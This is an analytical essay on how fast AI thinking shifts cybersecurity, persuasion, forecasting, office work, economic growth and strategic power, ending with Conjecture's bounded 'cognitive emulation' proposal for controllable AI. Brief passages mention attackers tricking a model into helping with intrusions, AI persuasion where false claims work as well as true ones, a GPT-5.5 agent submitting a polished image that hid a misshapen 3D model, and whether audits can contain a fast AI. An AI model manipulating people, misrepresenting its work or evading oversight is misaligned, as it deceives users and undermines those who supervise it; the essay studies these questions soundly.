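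The length of such a head start depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. AISI found that recent open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in most of 2025. If the lag stayed the same, open models would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warns that it can't predict this from its comparison, because the open models it tested had only caught up with models from before the latest jump in ability. The head start would also be shorter if attackers stole a closed model or tricked one into helping, as GTG-1002 did.

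Four months may be too short for defenders with early access, even though it is nearly three times the median of 43 days for a full patch. That median excludes flaws that were not fully repaired, which were 74% of those in Verizon's study. Defenders also have to find flaws before they can start repairing them. If they find thousands at once, the patches will reach companies that are already behind on patching.

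Early access to AI helps defenders most when they control every copy of the software. A large cloud company can find a flaw and repair its servers the same day. A small manufacturer without early access benefits only once its suppliers release patches and it installs them. Between release and installation, it may be worse off, because attackers can study the patches to find the flaws.

### What would decide the balance

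Over the next year or two, whether attackers or defenders gain the advantage depends mainly on how quickly organisations can install fixes or disconnect what they can't fix. Faster thinking has already helped both sides find flaws sooner, but installing fixes has been getting slower. This suggests that attackers will gain the advantage, especially against small organisations with old equipment and few staff. That judgement would be weaker if Verizon's 43-day figure fell despite the growing number of flaws, or if AI defenders regularly stopped AI attackers at the first machine in tests.

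In the long run, the number of flaws matters more. Suppose programmers add n exploitable flaws a year and defenders remove a fraction r of the existing stock each year. The stock then settles at about n/r. If fast AI lets people write three times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, n triples, and defenders have to triple r to keep the stock from growing. If AI also checks every program before release, or proves important parts of it correct, n could fall even while the amount of code grows.

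That would favour defenders if the repairs reach the machines. Software that updates itself gets them quickly. A pump controller whose manufacturer went out of business ten years ago may never get a patch, and a fast AI can't do much about that. Somebody would have to replace the controller or disconnect it from the network.

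## Persuasion, forecasting and remote office work

Persuading someone by text message, forecasting an election and drawing up a budget are all digital work. But the persuasion achieves its purpose only when the person changes their mind, the forecast only when the election takes place, and the budget only when a manager makes a decision. The table shows the five steps used earlier for each field.

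| Step | Persuasion | Forecasting | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | choose facts and arguments | research the question, estimate the odds | plan and draft |
| Act | send the message | publish the forecast | produce the files |
| Wait | the other person reads and replies | the event happens or doesn't | a client or colleague supplies missing information |
| Verify | ask whether they changed their mind | score the forecast | open the files and check them |
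| Accept | they vote, give or buy | somebody acts on the forecast | the client pays or a manager approves |

Faster thinking shortens the first two steps and does little for the rest. In forecasting, the third step can last for years.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

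All the human persuaders except the random group competed for prizes of up to £1,000, which gave them good reason to try hard. The debaters also chose the proposals they thought they could argue best. The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
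|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 56 | 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

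The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI, but the debaters' improvement was small enough to be chance. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Among people who opposed a proposal at first, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

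In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after the conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. People may give more freely from a bonus they have just received than from their own savings, but that applies equally to those who spoke with canvassers and those who spoke with Claude.

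### Speed, information or better arguments?

The AI wrote 294 words per reply, with a delay of less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds. At that pace, a debater would need more than eight and a half minutes to match the length of the AI's reply, and few people would wait that long for each message.

Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the AI had to write replies of about 51 words and take about 92 seconds over each. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. They think the AI normally wins by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under these limits. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasive effect (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

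The restriction both shortened and delayed the AI's replies, so we can't tell from it which change mattered more. Participants' ratings suggest that the lost information mattered more than the delay. Restricting the AI lowered its scores for strength of argument and for how much people had learned by about 12 points each. Its scores for making people feel understood and for being enjoyable to talk to fell by about half as much.

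But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they still made only four or five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. The debaters must have compensated in some other way, perhaps by choosing their facts better.

The AI shows little sign of arguing better than a champion debater when both write the same amount at the same pace, so persuasion is one of the few fields with experimental evidence that the gain comes largely from speed. A mind with a good debater's skill and 50 times the speed could write the 294 words in about ten seconds. It might still lack some of the AI's advantage, because the models can recall facts on almost any subject, while the debaters had to look them up beforehand.

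Human persuaders could probably also do better outside the experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, and didn't let persuaders type while waiting for a reply. A campaign could give its volunteers a file of prepared answers full of facts, which would supply much of the information without faster thinking.

### The reader sets the pace

At a normal reading speed of 240 words per minute, a 294-word reply takes over a minute to read. Six of them take more than seven minutes, or about half the conversation, and the participant spends much of the rest thinking and typing. The AI's delays add up to a few seconds at most, so an AI ten times faster would barely shorten the conversation.

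The AI also cannot keep adding information indefinitely, because someone who received 3,000 words per reply would skim them or leave. Readers already have trouble judging what they get. In the experiments, participants who received a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Checking the AI's 37 claims for even a minute each would take more than twice as long as the conversation.

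Beyond this point, more speed mainly lets a model hold more conversations at once. Six replies come to about 2,350 tokens, which a model writing 50 tokens per second produces in 47 seconds. One copy could therefore serve about 18 readers in turn during the 14 minutes, and a company can run many copies. A canvasser holding such conversations back to back, full time, would need about 130 years to complete a million.

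Readers' time is also limited. If a voter will spend 15 minutes on political messages this week, only one campaign gets to have a conversation with them. When every campaign has the same AI, they all compete for those 15 minutes, and writing faster doesn't give the voter more time.

### From paid participants to voters

It is unclear whether the effects would be as large in a real campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their volunteers about £12 an hour, and few voters would spend 14 minutes texting a campaign for nothing. The researchers cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, but use alone doesn't show that the conversations work.

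The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, between 5 and 10 months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

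A campaign's average effect on an electorate is roughly the share of voters who take part multiplied by the average shift among them. If 2% of voters complete a conversation and the AI moves them by 13 points, the average voter moves by about a quarter of a point immediately afterwards, and by about 0.04 points if only 1.9 points of the effect last. Doubling the number of people who reply would help as much as making the AI twice as persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise note that, in mass persuasion generally, the number of people who see a message tends to vary far more than how well it works.

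Fast AI has an advantage in timing because the effect of a conversation fades. A team of 100 canvassers who each hold four conversations an hour needs about a month of eight-hour days to complete 100,000. An AI could hold them all on the evening before the vote, leaving the effect less time to fade, if 100,000 people were willing to talk that evening.

### An AI wins a forecasting tournament

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament in which people and AI systems estimate the probabilities of events over about four months. Questions in summer 2026 included how much crude oil would cost and whether an American state would restrict data centres. On 5 September an AI won for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, built the winning system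 in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

In February the tournament's organiser, Metaculus (2026), reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would overtake them by the middle of 2027. The Cup result came sooner than that, but it doesn't settle whether AI is better than the professionals, because the Cup's human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI start-up Preseen, calls recent tournaments "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

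Better evidence comes from ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions from the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026 the institute concluded that AI systems probably matched superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* rated AI as good as or better than the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election.

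AI seems weaker on conditional questions, such as how a particular party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. When the institute tested these about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought it was still behind the top superforecasters. Forecasts over several years are harder to judge because capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to score them.

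### Why forecasters gain from speed

A forecast from human superforecasters may take a week and cost over $10,000, according to Hindustan Times. FutureSearch, a start-up, delivers one in ten minutes for a few dollars. If the human week contains forty hours of work, the AI is 240 times faster, but that figure doesn't measure how much faster a single mind thinks. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a demonstration in which the system started three helpers and read 16 websites within two minutes.

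Telling the Future argues that AI's main advantages in forecasting are speed and capacity, and that its judgement is generally worse than a person's. Human forecasters often rely on judgement because proper analysis would take too long. An AI can look up how often similar events have happened for almost every part of a question, even when the evidence is hard to find. For a question about Ethiopia, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from the electoral board's documents. More time may make up for poorer judgement here, as it did between chess engines of similar strength. The author has a stake in an AI forecasting company, but admitting that the product has worse judgement does not help to sell it.

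Speed also helps after the first forecast. The Cup rewards being close to the right answer for as long as possible, so a forecaster should update as soon as relevant news appears. Someone who follows 60 questions and takes half an hour to review each needs 30 hours per round. For most people that means a week or more, so news about the last question may be several days old when they reach it. An AI that needs five minutes per question finishes the round in five hours, or in five minutes if 60 copies split the questions.

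But being right a few minutes sooner hardly changes a score that builds up over four months. It matters much more to someone who trades on the news, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds have been the quickest to become customers.

Faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait to find out whether a forecast was right. In the demonstration, the AI took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, but nobody can score that answer for another fourteen years. Chaos, one of the limits on intelligence that Amodei describes, also restricts forecasting. Weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead, and some political questions may have a similar limit.

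Slow events would also make it hard for forecasters to learn from their mistakes, but developers can test an AI on past events instead. They give it only the information that was available on some past date, ask it to forecast what happened next, and compare its forecast with the known outcome. They can repeat this thousands of times with different instructions, whereas a person would remember the outcome after the first attempt. However, this method works properly only for events that came after the model's training data, so developers still have to wait for new events to get more good practice questions.

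Even an accurate forecast is useful only if it changes what somebody does. A company that learns in ten minutes that a new regulation is 80% likely may still take six months to agree on a response.

### Freelance projects and office files

Two benchmarks test AI on paid digital work beyond programming and research. The harder one, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), consists of 240 real projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, such as product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An AI succeeds on a project if human evaluators think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

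At first, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Newer models have since come out, so the current figure may well be higher.

Slowness doesn't explain most of the failures. Each agent had up to 24 hours, about twice the median professional's working time, and a budget that most projects didn't exhaust. In an earlier analysis of failed projects, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports amateurish quality in 46% and incomplete work in 36%. AI can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, yet it can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Success didn't fall as projects got longer, so a METR-style time horizon would be meaningless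 here.

People still have to check the results. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge, but it put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the human evaluators' figure. To judge a design properly, someone has to open it in professional software and look around, which AI agents also do badly. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen, which a client who looked only at the picture would have missed.

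GDPval, the benchmark that Cerebras used for its speed test, covers more ordinary office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) based its tasks on the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. Experts compare the AI's document, spreadsheet or presentation with one by a professional. In 2025 the best models were approaching the professionals' quality. OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than its predecessor while writing 22% fewer tokens, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This gain on OpenAI's own measure doesn't show how often the new model matches a professional.

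The two benchmarks differ so much partly because a neat spreadsheet is easier for a language model than an animated advertisement. Both also favor AI. Their tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, as Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or waiting months to see whether the work succeeded. Both benchmarks therefore exclude most of the waiting that real projects can involve.

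Epoch AI has tested models on tasks from its own office that require them to find the context themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Work that meets two thirds of the requirements may save much less than two thirds of the time, because a colleague has to find out which third is missing.

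### Waiting for a figure and a signature

Office tasks look very different depending on whether they end in a document or somebody's decision. Suppose a company asks for a recommendation on whether to renew a supplier contract. The analysis and writing take a person 10 hours. One figure is missing, and the colleague who has it takes 6 working hours to answer. A committee then decides at its next meeting, a working week later.

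| The task is finished when | Person (hours) | AI at k = 50 (hours) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| the report exists, with every figure supplied at the start | 10 | 0.2 | 50 |
| the report exists, including the missing figure | 16 | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| the committee has decided | 56 | 46.2 | 1.2 |

GDPval resembles the first row, while most jobs contain a good deal of the third. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post on the blog One Useful Thing, similarly defines general AI in a way that leaves out most actual jobs, because using a computer is only one of the tasks in them.

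A fast AI can shorten some of these waits. It can read the project at the start and ask all its questions at once, where a person might discover them one by one over several days. While it waits for the missing figure, it can write a version of the report for each likely value. This helps with the second row but not with the third, unless the committee is willing to meet sooner.

The committee members' attention is also limited. A manager who reads for two hours a day gets through about 29,000 words, which GPT-6 Astra can write in 14 minutes at its standard speed. Sending the manager ten times as many reports would only create a queue, so the extra thinking would be better used to make one report short and reliable.

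The same post gives an example of work that looks finished but isn't. Its author asked Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling sales representatives which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, and wrote a marketing plan. The business will earn money only if sales representatives notice the newsletter, read it and decide to pay.

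### More agents, but no more firms reporting profits

If decisions and approvals take up most of the time in office work, companies could use far more AI without earning noticeably more. This fits the results of *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), for which the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their company was scaling up its use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of all respondents who attributed any effect on operating profit to AI stayed at about 37%.

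The two figures don't cover quite the same companies. The share of smaller firms scaling agents was 22% in both years, so the overall increase was more modest. A yes-or-no question also misses growth at companies that had already seen some benefit. But the share reporting large benefits (at least 5% of operating profit) was also flat, at about 6%. All of this relies on respondents' own judgement of what AI contributed.

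Meanwhile, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. Both answers can be true, because an employee who writes a report in an hour instead of a day saves time, but the company gains only if the employee does something valuable with the other seven hours or if the report leads to an earlier decision. Companies had not generally used the saved time to employ fewer people. In the previous year's survey, 32% expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but only 14% now reported that it had.

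Nearly three quarters of the companies with large benefits had fundamentally redesigned how work moves through the organisation, compared with a quarter of the others. Tara Balakrishnan, who co-wrote the survey, thinks the limit is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change". McKinsey sells advice on this kind of redesign, and the group with large benefits had only 92 respondents. But the explanation is consistent with the arithmetic in the contract example, where the company can only get a large speedup by changing how it makes decisions.

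A company could remove the wait for a signature by letting the AI make some decisions itself, such as approving any refund under £50. The speed of the whole task would then depend almost entirely on how fast the AI thinks. Mistakes would also spread faster, since the AI could approve thousands of refunds under a faulty rule before a manager looks at the first one.

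## What a lead in digital work is worth in the rest of the world

Suppose one company's AI does mathematics, programming and cyber work fifty times faster than people. This lead has strategic value if it affects security, wealth or the course of AI development enough to change what others can do. A company that could secretly read a government's messages would have such a lead, while one that released better phone apps than its competitors probably wouldn't.

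Most of what people buy isn't digital, which limits how much richer a lead in digital work could make the world. This may do much less to limit the power that whoever holds the lead has over other people.

### Why unlimited software adds only 2%

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because a rubber seal called an O-ring had gone brittle in the cold. Better computers on board wouldn't have helped. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes how economists concluded from the accident that the most fragile or hardest-to-replace part limits any complicated process. Such weak links also hold back software releases. A building firm with free, unlimited design software still can't build more houses if it can't find more bricklayers.

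Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti are economists at Stanford. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they calculate what happens to total output if one input becomes unlimited and nothing else changes. Output is multiplied by:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the input's share of the economy and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which must be below 1. The formula follows from the one used earlier for AI and human effort. As AI effort A grows without limit, the term a·A^ρ shrinks to zero because ρ is negative, so output depends only on the other input.

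Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the result is 1/0.98, so unlimited software raises total output by 2.04%. Fifty times as much software raises it by 2.00%, so an infinitely fast programmer would add almost nothing to what a programmer at k = 50 achieves.

The history of computing partly supports this. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. The share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

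### How the assumed elasticity drives the result

The formula is very sensitive to σ. The table shows by how much total output is multiplied when an input becomes unlimited.

| σ | Software (s = 2%) | A third of the economy | Half of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 0.87 | 1.14 | 15 | 103 |

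The middle column is Jones and Tonetti's estimate for cognitive work, assuming it accounts for half of the two thirds of GDP that goes to labour. In January 2026 they used σ = 0.5 and found that automating all cognitive work would raise GDP by 50%. In March they lowered σ to 0.3, and the gain fell to 18% (19% with less rounding). Conversable Economist reports a 19% gain from Jones's latest article, with cognitive work at half of all inputs, which matches σ = 0.2.

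Economists have mostly measured a related quantity, how easily machines replace labour. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) cites a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87, which in the middle column gives anything from a 39% gain to a fifteenfold one. Jones and Tonetti argue that such estimates are too high for σ because they include firms' ability to shift more tasks to machines. Their argument is a good reason to choose a lower number, but it doesn't establish how much lower.

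Three other assumptions also keep the gain small:

- The 2% comes from the output of the publishing industry, which includes software companies but not the programmers who work for banks and car makers. If all programming came to 5% of GDP, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be about 5%.
- Nobody changes jobs. If everyone who makes software moved to other work and was equally productive there, the gain would roughly double, to 4%.
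- The set of tasks is fixed. People may use cheap software to do things that nobody does today, which the formula leaves out.

The calculation also leaves out research. In a second model by Jones and Tonetti, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than on the old trend. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes around then. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model has a single pool of ideas that help every task, whereas companies would aim their research at the weak links, where it would be most profitable.

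Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that once machines can do every task that growth requires, human labour is no longer the weak link and σ no longer matters much. The author expects robots that match a typical human worker by about 2030, and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. This disagreement is more about robots than software. A fast digital AI could help design the robots, but somebody still has to build hundreds of millions of them.

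### What automating all remote work would add

Software is only one kind of digital work. An AI with a competent person's abilities could do any job that needs only a computer and an internet connection. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* estimates what that would be worth.

GPT-4o labeled the tasks in a large American database of occupations and classified about 34% of them as ones people could do remotely. Whole jobs are harder to move online, because all five of the most important tasks were remote in only 13% of occupations. An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman of who could work from home in the pandemic estimated that 37% of jobs, which paid 46% of all wages, could be done remotely.

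Epoch AI then imagines that AI increases the remote workforce 100 to 1,000 times and that half of the displaced workers move to in-person work. GDP about doubles if σ = 0.5 and grows more than tenfold if σ = 10. The author considers the larger increase more likely.

The doubling comes from much the same arithmetic as Jones and Tonetti's figures, though it sounds far more dramatic. Making a third of the economy unlimited at σ = 0.5 multiplies output by 1.5. The displaced workers then enlarge the in-person workforce by about a quarter, which raises the factor to 1.9. Epoch AI's model also contains only labour, so shortages of land, machines or energy can't limit output. If remote tasks are 34% of labour and labour is two thirds of GDP, s is only 23%, and the gain before anyone changes jobs is 29%. Using Dingel and Neiman's share of wages instead raises s to 31%.

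The case for a high σ relies partly on the pandemic. About a third of American workers went remote, yet GDP fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Fitting the formula to such data gives σ = 12.9, which the author says to take "with a huge grain of salt". The other evidence is a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace each other. Corrected for publication bias, these estimates suggest a σ of about 4.

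Neither supports a tenfold gain very well. The jobs that moved online in 2020 were the ones that could, and an accountant who does the same accounts at home hasn't replaced any in-person work. Governments also spent heavily to keep the economy going. And σ may fall as remote work becomes abundant. A bank can replace its branches with an app, but more apps after that can't replace physical work such as repairing roofs. *GATE* (2025) acknowledges a similar weakness in Epoch AI's own growth model, which uses a fixed number to represent how human and AI labour complement each other.

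A gain between 20% and a doubling therefore seems easier to defend than a tenfold one. That would still be a lot, since doubling GDP within a decade takes growth of more than 7% a year, compared with a long-run American average of about 2% per person. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* argues that sectors that don't improve would slow growth less than economists think, because people can add AI workers much faster than human ones, but it recommends only moderate confidence in either direction.

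### Research or ordinary work?

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues against the view, which it finds in Amodei's essay among others, that AI's largest effect will come through research. If it did, a lead in a few intellectual fields might be enough to transform everything else.

American output per hour of work rose by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Private research and development contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that and public research about the same, so research accounts for only about a fifth of the growth. Roughly half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings. Employers also spend about twenty times as much on labour in general as on labour for research, and a 1% increase in labour probably raises output about five times as much as a 1% increase in research.

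Research jobs also involve more than intellectual work. Epoch AI judged that only 6 of 14 tasks that medical scientists do need nothing beyond abstract reasoning, and only one of those 6 is among the five most important tasks. By the time AI can do the whole job, it should be able to do most ordinary jobs too.

Epoch AI estimates that 1% more research would raise output by about 0.3%, compared with 0.6% for 1% more labour, even if research caused all the growth that equipment and extra labour don't explain. This estimate includes the benefits of research that go to people other than those who pay for it, which the figures above may miss.

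A better reply is that AI may expand research and labour by very different amounts. Suppose it increases research a thousandfold but only doubles the total supply of labour, because robots are scarce. With those two figures, research would eventually multiply output by 1,000^0.3, or about 8, and labour by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Even if research were only a fifth as powerful as labour, it would still multiply output by about 2.3. But a thousandfold increase in thinking isn't a thousandfold increase in research if the laboratories stay the same size. The reply works best for research that needs no laboratory, and much of that, such as pure mathematics, does little for output.

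AI research is the most important exception, because better AI can do more of everything else. Epoch AI thinks a self-sustaining loop of AI improving AI software would be "about as likely as not" if researchers' effort were the only input. But experiments also need computing power, and with an elasticity of 0.7 between effort and computing power, the loop would fade before software became ten times more efficient. That would fall short of explosive growth, but anyone whose AI cost a fifth as much to run would still have a serious advantage over competitors.

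Epoch AI predicted that AI would take over ordinary work before research, which has been only partly right so far. AI still can't do a researcher's whole job, but it has taken over some parts of research that are limited mainly by thinking, such as proving theorems, before most office work.

### From a computer to the physical world

An AI that exists only on computers can still affect the physical world through money, people, designs and machines that run on software. The delays in the table are rough guesses for a rich country.

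| Channel | First effect | Large effect | What it waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned money | seconds (trading) to a month (an invoice) | years, for a big company | customers, payment |
| Hired people | hours, for an errand | months, for a skilled team | applicants, notice periods, training |
| Better designs | a day, for a 3D-printed part | one to three years for a factory product, about ten for a drug | prototypes, tests, tooling, approval |
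| Control of software-run systems | seconds, with access | days to months, if it has to break in | access, and the speed of the machinery |

Money is the most general way for a lead in digital work to affect the rest of the world. In an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of America's, a 2% gain is $600 billion a year. Competition would pass most of this on to customers, but a company that kept even a tenth of it could buy a great many chips and run more copies of its AI. The chips need a data centre, however, and a large one usually takes a year or more to build.

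Hired people work at human speed, but a fast AI can direct thousands of them at once and answer each one's questions immediately. It could organise a building site better than most managers, although the concrete would still need weeks to reach full strength.

Speeding up the design of a physical product speeds up its release by much less, because the product still has to be tested and put into production. Suppose a better pump takes fourteen months: six to design, two to test and six to put into production. At k = 50, the design takes under four days, but the pump still reaches customers after about eight months. That six-month lead might win the company the market, but making the AI ten times faster would add only about three days to it.

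Control through software has by far the shortest delay, because the machines already exist. A warehouse owner can install a better control program on every robot overnight. An intruder in a power company's network may be able to switch off a substation in seconds. This route to physical effects is open mainly to people who own the machines or take control of them without permission.

### Small in GDP, large in security

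Weak links limit the gain from improving one input but increase the harm from damaging it. Jones warns in the same essay that they may therefore slow the benefits of AI and speed up the risks. His example is a bad actor who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Under the earlier formula, losing software lowers output far more than gaining it raises output. If software is 2% of the economy and σ = 0.5, having ten times as much working software raises output by 1.8%. If an attack leaves people with a tenth as much, output falls by 15%, and with a hundredth as much, it falls by 66%. Anyone who could credibly threaten such an attack would have far more influence than software's share of GDP suggests.

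Losses would be this large only if the damage lasted. A 15% fall in output that ends after a week reduces the year's output by about 0.3%, and companies can restore backups or go back to paper for a while. But a fast attacker could also damage the backups, and a threat of attack may work even if nobody carries it out.

Espionage has strategic value without adding to GDP. Reading another government's negotiating position or stealing an AI company's latest model adds nothing to anyone's output, but either could change what the victim is able to do next. Defence also has value that GDP doesn't measure, such as when a company prevents an attack by closing the last easy way into a country's power grid.

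A human-bounded AI could probably achieve much of this. Skilled people already find flaws and break into networks, and a fast AI could do the same work on hundreds of systems in the time they need for a few. Somebody would have to use it this way or allow it to act this way.

### Racing against AI without the limit

Conjecture, an AI safety company, proposed cognitive emulation partly for its strategic value. According to its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), builders could predict and limit what such systems can do, and people would use them to speed up work on hard problems, including how to keep much smarter AI under control. Conjecture calls this a promising way of "ending the acute risk period before the first AGI is deployed". The acute risk period is the time when somebody might release an AI that nobody can control, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI with the full range of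 human abilities.

The main difficulty is that the bounded AI has a speed advantage over people but not over AI without such a limit, which can run just as fast on the same chips. The unbounded AI may also reason better. Extra thinking time can make up for a modest gap in quality, as it did between chess engines, but the unbounded AI's developers can pay for extra speed too. Conjecture concedes that its method is a slower path to AGI, and that most other developers are racing to build systems as powerful and general as possible.

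The bounded AI doesn't have to win every contest, though. It has to finish certain work in time. Suppose the work needs W years of thinking by a human team and V years of waiting, and that others will release a dangerous AI in D years. The plan succeeds if:

V + W/k < D

With 50 years of thinking and 2 of waiting, the work takes 3 years at k = 50 and 2.5 at k = 100. Either is fast enough if D is 4 years, but if D is 2, no speedup is enough because the waiting alone takes that long. The waiting would include building the bounded AI, testing the methods on real models and persuading other developers to adopt them, and persuasion may well take the longest. D may shrink if those developers use fast AI in their own research.

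Some results would hold up against a more intelligent opponent. Once a proof assistant has confirmed that a program can't leak a password in a particular way, even a smarter attacker has to look for a mistake in the proof's assumptions or another way to get the password. A human-level AI with enough time can therefore settle some questions permanently. Persuasion, strategy and the search for unknown flaws offer no such guarantee, so a more intelligent opponent keeps its advantage in those.

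The plan looked easier when Conjecture published it in February 2023. Since then, AI systems without the plan's limit have proved theorems that leading mathematicians had failed to prove, and have taken over simulated company networks. Whether or not these systems count as AGI, a bounded AI that arrived now would start behind them in the fields where its speed helps most. That seems to weaken the claim that it could end the dangerous period by getting there first.

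Fast human-level AI could have much greater strategic value if governments or companies restricted unbounded AI. Because of weak links, such a restriction would cost less than it sounds. In the software example, stopping at fifty times human output lowers GDP by only 0.04% compared with unlimited software, so a country with fast human-level AI might be willing to give up the rest. It would lose more if smarter AI could do things that no amount of human-level thinking can, such as replacing years of drug trials with accurate predictions. Security is again the hard case, because a country that secretly broke the rule could gain a decisive advantage from a difference in ability that barely affects GDP.

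## Whether an AI of human ability stays safe when it is fast

Laws, audits and locks work reasonably well against people, so they might also work against an AI that reasons no better than a person. The cognitive emulation proposal depends on this. But auditors and judges are used to people who need days or months to do things that a fast AI of human ability may do in minutes.

### Staying within the human range

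Conjecture published its proposal for cognitive emulation in February 2023. The company wanted AI that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A cognitive emulation would imitate the steps of human reasoning without simulating neurons. Its builders would assemble it from parts they understood and keep track of any they didn't. Conjecture uses "Magic" to mean computation that works without anyone knowing how, which includes most of modern machine learning and a good deal of human intuition.

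The safety comes from people's long experience of what human minds can do and how they fail. Conjecture argues that ordinary laws wouldn't work on AGI because nobody can ensure its abilities stay within the limits those laws assume. If builders could guarantee those limits, the laws would work. Conjecture doesn't claim that people are naturally good, and it warns that a malicious or careless user could still do great harm.

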